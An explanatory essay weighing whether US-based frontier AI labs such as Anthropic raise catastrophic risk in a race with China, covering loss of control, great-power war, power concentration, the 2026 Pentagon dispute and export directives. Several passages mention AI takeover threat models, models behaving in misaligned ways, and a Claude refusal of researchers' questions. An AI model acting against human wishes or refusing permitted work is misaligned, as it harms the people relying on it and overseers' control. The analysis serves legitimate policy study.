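# Whether an AI lab's location in the United States raises catastrophic risk, given a race with China

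## The question and the comparisons inside it

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI have their headquarters in the United States, several of them in or near San Francisco. The US government sees itself as racing China to build even more capable systems. People who worry about AI disagree about whether these companies' location makes a catastrophe more or less likely. The disagreement is easiest to see through a single company, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has its head office in San Francisco. Anthropic is a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds AI models at or near the best current level of capability. The question is whether the world is in more danger with Anthropic in San Francisco than it would be if the company were in London or Beijing, or did not exist.

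OpenAI is in the same city as Anthropic, and Google and Meta have their headquarters a little to the south. The main foreign competitors are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou and Moonshot AI in Beijing. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. The Next Web (2026), covering the same index in April, gave 50 and 30, which is nearly the same ratio. Private investment was far more lopsided, with $285.9 billion going to American AI in 2025, including $218 billion to California alone, and $12.4 billion to Chinese AI. Yet Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

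### Three catastrophes

"Danger" here covers three different outcomes. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them. AI systems have already acted against human wishes on a small scale. The first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's share prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The company also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A catastrophe would also require a system that nobody can switch off. Most people who fear this have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

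Great-power war means war between nuclear-armed states such as the United States and China. AI could cause one even if no AI system misbehaves, because a government that expects its rival to pull permanently ahead has a reason to strike while it still can. *Please don't win the AI race* is a fictional account in which Congress gradually comes to support an ultimatum demanding that China halt AI development and threatening a pre-emptive nuclear strike if it does not comply quickly. The story illustrates how such a war could start, but it is not evidence of how likely one is.

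The last outcome is a permanent concentration of power, in which a small group gains power that courts, voters, armies and rivals can no longer check. Its best-known form is the Orwellian state, which uses constant surveillance and automated enforcement to make opposition impossible. In a passage quoted in *China Derangement Syndrome*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to repress their citizens in ways that would be extremely hard to reform or overthrow. Such a state could last permanently because it could replace soldiers, censors and clerks, who sometimes refused to serve past tyrannies, with software that would not refuse. The small group does not have to be a government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a point in a very fast AI take-off at which the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence,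 AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled people) determines what happens next for everyone else. That project would then choose for itself whether to hand power back.

A lab's location can lower one of these risks and raise another. If American labs are far ahead of Chinese ones, they can use some of their lead for safety work without a treaty with Beijing, which makes loss of control less likely. But the same lead brings a few Americans closer to unchecked power and gives Beijing a motive to act before it can no longer catch up. The June 2026 essay *China won't win the AI race* argues that the Chinese Communist Party's preoccupation with holding on to power should make it wary of an AI that nobody controls. If so, that preoccupation makes a runaway system less likely under the Party, even though it also makes an Orwellian state more likely.

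Anyone who says it would be "worse" for one country to win should say which catastrophe they mean, and many people do not. In the LessWrong discussion under *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one participant recalls the same people telling him at different times that a Chinese victory would make an AI takeover more likely and that Chinese values would make for a worse future. He guesses that they pick whichever reason will persuade the listener. Another participant says this does not match his own experience. The word "takeover" is also ambiguous, since some readers take it to include a government using obedient AI to seize the world, while others mean only a takeover by AI that obeys no one.

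### What "location" covers

A lab's location also has several parts: its incorporation, staff, compute, capital and model weights, each of which can be in a different country. The common factor is jurisdiction, meaning which state can use its laws and force to reach them.

Incorporation is the simplest part and perhaps the least informative. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must therefore weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The filing gives a street address in San Francisco for the "principal executive offices", which Mint identifies as a mail drop that many local start-ups use. A company could change an entry of that kind with some paperwork, without moving its engineers.

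Anthropic's staff are harder to move. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi gives a headcount of about 5,300 from the prospectus. Komo's *Anthropic offices* lists offices in New York, London, Paris, Munich, Tokyo, Seoul, Bengaluru and Sydney, but puts the company's main base in San Francisco. It is an unofficial directory and therefore a weak source.

AI labs also need compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI. Anthropic rents most of what it uses. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the company has promised to pay Google some $114.5 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion over the next seven to ten years. All three are American companies. The United States has 5,427 data centres, by Stanford HAI's count, more than ten times as many as any other country. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading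 AI chips inside them. American labs therefore depend on an island that China claims, as would labs in Paris or Toronto.

Capital is more mixed. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to six companies when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. TSMC was one of them, and the other five were American. The sale is weak evidence of foreign influence, because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. The seven founders together hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. An investor that also supplies chips or data centres probably has more leverage through the supply contract than through its shares.

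The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief or government that copies them has the model without needing the company or its staff. A model runs where its weights are, so every data centre that serves customers needs a copy, whatever country it is in. A lab could be incorporated in Canada and have its researchers in London while its weights were stored on machines in Virginia, within reach of an American court order.

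### Four comparisons

"More dangerous than what?" is a separate matter, and much of the quarrel comes from people who have different alternatives in mind.

Suppose first that the same lab were in an allied democracy that is a middle power, such as Britain, Canada, France or Japan. China's distance from the frontier might hardly change, but a different government could give the lab orders and would protect it from spies. People who fear Washington's power over AI may welcome the move, though those who worry about weights leaking may not if the new host has weaker defences. Arguments about the merits of Chinese rule have almost no bearing on this comparison.

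They matter a great deal for a move to China, which would put the lab's people and models within the Communist Party's reach and would also narrow or erase the American lead. Debates about location usually compare the United States with China, though hardly anyone faces that choice. A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, describes the real options better. People tend to choose between AGI in the United States with China six to twelve months behind, and AGI in the United States with China three to six months behind. On that description, most decisions affect the length of the lead but not which country leads. The value of a few extra months depends on how the leader uses them.

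Removing the lab altogether raises the separate question of who would fill the gap. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, as CNA notes. Otherwise, many of them would presumably have kept building models at OpenAI or a competitor, and Anthropic's customers would have bought from someone else. The world would have one fewer lab in the race and might have gained some time, but it would lack any safety work that only Anthropic would have done. A person can think the lab is better located in San Francisco than in Beijing and still wish that nobody had founded it.

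Finally, the United States could have one lab instead of several. This arrangement, in which a country or alliance has only one developer of the most capable AI, is called a centralised project. It would end the rivalry between American companies and might lengthen their lead over China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (also posted on LessWrong) finds it very unclear whether the change would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate so much power. The effect on the contest with China is also uncertain. According to the essay, the model weights would probably be harder to steal, but China might try harder to steal them, or might blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. A government that had centralised its labs to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with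 a longer lead.

### A formula for keeping count

A small piece of bookkeeping keeps these comparisons apart. Let q be the chance that a developer based in the United States is first to a decisive capability. Let U be the risk of catastrophe if the United States is first, and C the risk if China is first. The overall risk R is then

R = qU + (1 − q)C.

Since a third country might get there first, a fuller version gives each possible winner its own chance and its own risk:

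R = qU + cC + tT, where q + c + t = 1.

Here c is the chance that China is first, t is the chance that a developer anywhere else is first, and T is the risk if that happens. For a lab in San Francisco, t is close to zero, so the short version, which omits t, is enough. If a frontier lab moved to Canada, t would be large enough to include.

A "decisive" advantage is a lead in AI large enough to overpower every rival, including nuclear-armed states. One commenter on *China won't win the AI race* complains that most people who invoke such an advantage have barely examined the idea, and adds that a country with a large military lead could still suffer nuclear retaliation. If no lead is ever decisive, being first matters less than the formula implies, and the loser's behaviour matters too.

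U and C each cover all three catastrophes. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* divides C in a similar way, into the effects of Chinese leadership on human flourishing, misaligned AI and war. Adding the parts together requires judging how bad each would be relative to the others, so two people who agree on every probability may still disagree on R if they weigh permanent tyranny against extinction differently.

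Most public argument is about whether C is larger than U. If it is, anything that lowers q looks harmful. But moving a lab can change q, U and C together. Write q′, U′ and C′ for the values after the move. The change in risk is

R′ − R = (q′ − q)(U − C) + q′(U′ − U) + (1 − q′)(C′ − C).

The first product is the effect of changing who is likely to win. If C exceeds U and the move lowers q, both brackets are negative, so the product is positive and risk rises. The other two products measure how much more or less dangerous each winner becomes because of the move, and they can outweigh the first. A lab's departure from the United States might lower q slightly but calm both governments, so that U, C and R all fall. It might instead bring the two countries level and frighten both into cutting safety work, so that all three products raise risk.

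These comparisons are hard to separate when people estimate the risks numerically. One participant in the discussion of *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* attributes roughly two fifths of the harm of a Chinese victory to a higher risk of misaligned takeover and three fifths to a worse future under human control. He qualifies this split because worlds in which China wins are mostly worlds in which the two countries were close, and a close contest itself causes takeover risk. Part of the apparent danger from China therefore comes from racing, in which each side speeds up or cuts safety work because it fears the other will be first. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes the related point that the United States could come out of an arms race stronger relative to its rival (a higher q in the formula) and still be worse off in absolute terms (a higher R).

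The formula assumes that somebody reaches a decisive capability but does not include when. If a lab's absence delayed that by two years, the delay would count as a benefit only if it reduced U or C.

Most of the debate is among four positions. The first is that a US location lowers risk, because an American winner is less dangerous than a Chinese one and American labs keep an American victory likely. The second is that it intensifies a race in which American labs push one another and China to move faster, so U and C both rise, whoever wins. The third is that it concentrates power. On this view U is itself high, because an American lead could give one company or one government unchecked power, and the US government has already shown in its 2026 disputes with Anthropic that it will pressure a lab to get what it wants. The fourth is that one lab's location hardly matters, because several American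 rivals would carry on much as before and the effect on R would be too small for anyone to be sure even of its direction.

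## What the US government can do to an AI lab on its territory

A government with jurisdiction over a lab can refuse to buy from it, forbid it to do some things and try to compel it to do others. In 2026 the US government did the first two to Anthropic and threatened to do the third. The longest dispute was between Anthropic and the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) over how the military may use Claude.

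### The Pentagon's demand

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

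In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei explained in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he objected partly to the word "lawful", arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, a model could read all the scattered records that a government may lawfully hold about millions of people, which no staff could do.

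On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone affiliated with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implied that the Pentagon needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

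### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

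That last order, made in a social media post, was potentially the most damaging. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic rents most of its compute from them. Read literally, the order would have cut Anthropic off from the machines it uses to train and run its models, which no foreign government could have done with such a post.

Civilian agencies obeyed within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue, if the measures took full effect. The government did not rebut the estimate.

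The Pentagon's conduct makes it hard to believe that it feared sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, signed a memorandum on 2 March calling Anthropic a "hostile" company and an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

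### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. The rulings seem to contradict each other mostly because the laws differ.

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Anthropic challenged its designation under this section, and the orders from Trump and Hegseth, in court in San Francisco. Judge Lin suspended all of them in late March, and the government appealed within days, as Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported. On 27 August she made the suspension permanent. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had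 in effect blacklisted it without a hearing, and had exceeded its powers under the statute. Each ground was sufficient alone.

The judge's factual findings matter as much as her legal ones. The government relied entirely on Michael's four-page memorandum, which suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust a firm that criticised it in the press.

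The other law is Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control over how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one.

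The D.C. Circuit majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, whereas Section 3252 requires an adversary. The majority accepted that Anthropic had no access to deployed models but held that the way the company trains Claude could still constrain military operations. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

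| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The evidence that Claude might fail in an operation was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two incidents the majority relied on. In the first, Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. According to Judge Lin, who appears to describe the same incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, which is more restrictive than the government version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.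 In the second, Anthropic had supposedly objected to a planned operation. Judge Lin found only that an unnamed executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and that Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that Section 4713 also requires malice. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

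On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number to base a forecast on.

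At the start of December 2026, Anthropic is under a partial ban. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may deal with Anthropic in their other business. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. The government made refusal expensive, but a lab with enough other customers could afford it. Anthropic had not given way, and it had just listed its shares at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

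### Should a company decide how the military uses AI?

The government's principle is a serious one. Voters can remove a president but cannot remove Amodei. If every supplier could attach its own moral conditions, the country's defence would depend partly on the opinions of executives whom nobody elected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. His complaint is about a supplier on which the military depends and which still keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Michael made a practical version of the argument on CNBC. The Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, he said, so an AI that they may not use for weapons development is no use to them. (He described Anthropic's terms as also forbidding "battlefield management". The California record mentions only the two restrictions.)

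Anthropic accepts the government's principle. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. If a company will not sell for a certain purpose, officials can still buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. On this view, the principle justifies ending the contract, which Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but not telling thousands of other firms to stop dealing with Anthropic.

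The reply is convincing while several labs have models of similar quality. It would be much weaker if one lab were far ahead, because the military could not turn to another lab and the leading lab's refusal would be a veto over national policy. Some people want a single American lab to lead by a wide margin, but that would probably bring this conflict back and make it harder to resolve.

If elected officials should decide how AI is used, Congress could settle by statute whether the military may use it for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause would instead leave the executive to interpret older laws, often in secret, with few outsiders able to object. Anthropic's two restrictions were a poor substitute for legislation, but they added one more obstacle to those uses.

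Anthropic's restrictions on military use of Claude were a weaker obstacle than either side's rhetoric suggested, because they were purely contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. An official who broke the contract might never have been caught. A model that refuses orders is harder to bypass, and the D.C. Circuit's majority treated the possibility of such refusals as a security risk. A lab that wants Pentagon business now has a reason to train its military models to refuse less.

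Hegseth used the designation to seek a supplier with fewer objections. Pressure on labs to supply AI without limits makes it easier for a future government to replace soldiers and clerks who might refuse its orders, so the designation could increase the risk of concentrated power. It could also reduce the risk from unpredictable models in weapons systems, because the D.C. Circuit's broad reading would let a cautious defence secretary exclude such a model without proving that anybody meant harm.

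The designation does not stop Anthropic from training a more capable system or releasing one to the public, so it has almost no effect on how dangerous the models are.

### The directive of June 2026

Export controls come closer to giving the government power over a model's release. They forbid sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals without permission. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which administers most of these controls, issued a directive that cut foreign nationals off from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied to customers and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department later lifted it.

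Under the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of American export rules, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. This is called a "deemed export". An American firm may therefore need a licence before it shows an Indian engineer on a work visa a design that her American colleague can see freely. The general rule exempts permanent residents and recognised refugees.

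The rule fits the transfer of model weights fairly well, but ordinary use less well. A customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not the weights, and the Commerce Department has generally treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export of the program. An order that stops foreigners from using a model at all therefore relies on a broader definition of export than usual.

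The government can also impose export controls quickly. The Commerce Department can write to a single company and require a licence to export a particular product, without first publishing a general rule or going to court. It did this to the chip designer Nvidia in August 2022, when it restricted sales of two advanced AI chips to China. A lab that receives such an order has to comply even if it plans to contest it.

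This speed could be valuable in an emergency. If a newly released model turned out to help people build weapons, or to be easy for foreign intelligence services to exploit, the government could quickly cut off a large share of its users. It could also protect an American lead by keeping the most capable models away from Chinese users.

A ban on foreign access is poorly suited to a loss of control, however, because it lets Americans keep using the model. A system that acts against human wishes is dangerous whatever its user's nationality. The ban could even slow the response if it locked out foreign researchers who were studying the model's faults. To stop a dangerous model properly, the government would have to restrict its use by everyone, including the lab that made it, which deemed-export rules alone do not do.

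The same power could also make a catastrophe worse, because officials could use it to punish a lab. A frontier lab sells worldwide and employs people from many countries, so an order cutting off its foreign customers and staff would hurt it badly. An administration could threaten such an order over a technical danger, or over the lab's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance. In the Pentagon dispute, the government gave a security reason that Judge Lin found to be a pretext. Courts may take months to tell a real danger from a pretext, and they defer heavily to the executive on national security.

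A US location also exposes foreign users to US government decisions. A hospital in Paris that relies on an American model could lose access overnight, even though it has no vote in US elections. If the lab moved abroad, the US government would lose some of this control, but perhaps not all, because US export rules can apply to American technology and chips in other countries.

### Contracts and compulsion

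The government can also influence a lab less conspicuously, most often by buying from it. Contracts can make AI safer. Before the Pentagon uses a new version of Claude, it and outside cloud companies test the model's security and behaviour without Anthropic's supervision. A government that bought AI on a large scale could ask for much stronger evidence of safety and refuse any model that lacked it. Firms that wanted the business would have to comply, even without a new law.

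Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause uses the same purchasing power to the opposite effect, rewarding the labs that set the fewest conditions. One lab's refusal has a limited effect because the Pentagon can sign with a competitor. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The clause could therefore weaken limits on military use across the industry, even if Anthropic never accepts it.

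The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Presidents have mostly used it to obtain more goods, such as military equipment or medical supplies. Nobody has established whether it can force an AI company to remove a safety restriction.

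The answer may depend on what counts as the product. The regulations under the Act let a supplier turn down an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were among those terms, and that it did not supply a version of Claude fit for autonomous killing. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the existing model with the two restrictions removed from the contract. That reply is more plausible for a restriction that exists only on paper than for a refusal Anthropic has trained into the model, because removing the refusal would mean ordering engineers to build something new. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on it.

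If the Act does reach that far, it could increase the risk from concentrated power more than the supply chain designation does, because it would force a company to give up its limits, which a designated company keeps even though it loses business.

The government has also used the Defense Production Act for safety. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Act's information-gathering powers to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. These reports could help officials notice a dangerous model, but officials would need another power to stop its release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

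### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Since the summer the administration has also asked the labs to restrain themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and an outside auditor at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

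An honest audit could still reduce the chance of a catastrophe, because an outsider may notice a danger that a company's own staff have missed or have reasons to ignore. The accord matters most when a lab believes that delay would let a competitor win, but that is also when the lab is least likely to keep to it. A lab that broke its promise would lose some reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill. Companies that saw what happened to Anthropic in February have a strong reason to keep that goodwill, so they may be more likely to comply than the accord's legal status suggests. But a company that complies out of fear of the president may also comply when he wants something less safe.

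In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. A new office can gather expertise and help the government act quickly, but it has no legal powers beyond those Congress has granted, so its effect will depend largely on how it uses them. If the force concentrated on dangerous releases, it could turn the June directive's clumsy approach into something useful. If it concentrated instead on obtaining the most capable models for the government without conditions, it would continue the Pentagon's campaign with better information about the labs.

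## The case that a US location lowers the risk

Many people accept that the Pentagon would find it harder to threaten a lab in London or Toronto but still want the frontier labs in the United States. They think somebody will build superintelligence soon and fear what would follow if China did it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known defence of this view in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Amodei has argued for a more conditional version since 2024.

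The argument has four premises: someone will build superintelligence soon, whoever does so first may gain a decisive advantage, a longer lead gives more time for safety work, and an American developer would use the power better than one under the Chinese Communist Party. A lab's location matters because the lab adds to the lead of the country with jurisdiction over it. People tend to argue about the race itself and take these premises for granted, which *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* criticizes, so it helps to examine them one at a time.

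### Aschenbrenner's version and Amodei's

Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would make a dictatorship permanent. He writes that he trusts democracy because it lets people experiment and correct their mistakes. His argument does not assume that American values are superior, and he says he does not know what the right values are.

Aschenbrenner also thinks China could catch up quickly. In the decade before he wrote, it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it might be able to power larger data centres. He also considered American labs' security so poor that Chinese spies could easily steal their key algorithms or model weights. He therefore wants the labs to protect their secrets, build their data centres in the United States and work with the military and intelligence agencies.

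Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped even its opponents would eventually want the same bargain.

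In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei still supports the coalition and wants tighter chip controls, but he no longer lists scaling up quickly among the coalition's aims. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against their own people. Anthropic used to ask mainly for transparency laws, but Amodei now wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three). He also wants the government to be able to block the release of a model that fails.

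These conditions make his case more persuasive because he no longer asks anyone to trust a democracy simply for being one. He worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". But the United States, the coalition's strongest member, does not yet meet his conditions. By his own account, American law still lets the government buy personal data in bulk and analyse it.

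### Will someone build it soon?

Amodei usually speaks of "powerful AI" instead of superintelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. He expects such a model if AI keeps improving with computing power at the present rate for another year or two. Aschenbrenner expected AGI around 2027.

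Amodei has evidence for his forecast, though his company's valuation depends partly on such forecasts. He notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Other forecasters have also moved their predicted dates earlier, though still well after his. Ajeya Cotra, who studies when AI could transform the economy, moved her median date for when training such a system would be affordable from 2052 to 2037.

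The case for a US location weakens over time. The American lead depends heavily on chips, and Aschenbrenner himself thought China had a reasonable chance of making adequate AI chips in large numbers within a few years. A lab that adds to the American lead in 2027 may therefore add little to it in 2037.

The premise that someone will build superintelligence anyway supports racing only if China would continue alone, which depends on China's intentions. If Chinese developers mostly follow the Americans, an American slowdown might delay superintelligence for everybody.

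### Would being first be decisive?

Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the coalition's 20 to 30 years did. Amodei similarly suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

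Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could overcome them too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. All of this would have to work almost perfectly the first time, and nobody could safely test it on China's arsenal beforehand. It would also require factories and enormous quantities of hardware, which take time to build however good the designs are. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that unknown obstacles could slow this down, but still thinks a lead of only months might be enough.

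Aschenbrenner's view has limited historical support. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, countries rarely gain much from being first with a technology. Computers helped to break German codes in the Second World War, but did not otherwise change the balance of power, and every developed country now has them. The atomic bomb is the best example for his view, but America's enemies soon had bombs too. One commenter on *China won't win the AI race* expects most of the strategic gains from AI to come from automating industry. He thinks China has a better chance at that, and that such a victory would be less decisive.

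Aschenbrenner's second premise also gives China a stronger motive to strike before it is too late, which complicates the case for an American lead. He accepts this, and expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", at least initially. The more useful a lead is, the more an American lead raises the risk of war and lowers the risk of Chinese domination.

### What a lead buys

The argument about loss of control depends mostly on the third premise. Developers may need to stop at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to check that a new system is trustworthy. They may also need to move much of their compute from making models more capable to making them safer. A developer two years ahead has time to do this. Aschenbrenner calls using a lead this way "cashing in". He thinks a developer with a two-month lead would almost certainly race on, for fear of what its rival was about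 to do.

Amodei gave the same reason when the newsletter ChinaTalk asked how someone who had warned about racing could support export controls. If the two countries are level at every stage, he said, it will be rational for both to keep pushing. His answer depends on the difference between two ways a country can lengthen its lead, going faster and holding its rival back. Going faster leaves less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Withholding chips from China lengthens the lead without speeding up any American lab, though it may provoke China into trying harder.

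In a policy paper about 2028, Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. To do so, they would have to stop Chinese companies from evading chip controls and from distilling American models, which means training on their outputs. Both measures would help Anthropic commercially, so its estimate deserves some caution. The narrow gap between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026 suggests that the lead was much smaller then.

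*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the chance of an AI takeover under five scenarios, which range from strong political will to almost none. The risk is 7% in Plan A, where governments cooperate and safety researchers get ten years, and 75% in Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. The gap suggests that extra time matters a great deal, but the scenarios also differ in political will. Plan A also relies on international agreement, and an American lead is probably a poor substitute for that.

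Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty as fanciful. He argues that two governments that understood the danger of AI would also understand how much they could gain from it, and either could cheat by secretly starting a crash programme. If he is right, an American lead is the only option. But a lead could also make an agreement easier to reach. China might take American warnings about AI more seriously if the US were ahead, because the warnings would not look like an excuse to stop a competitor that was about to overtake it.

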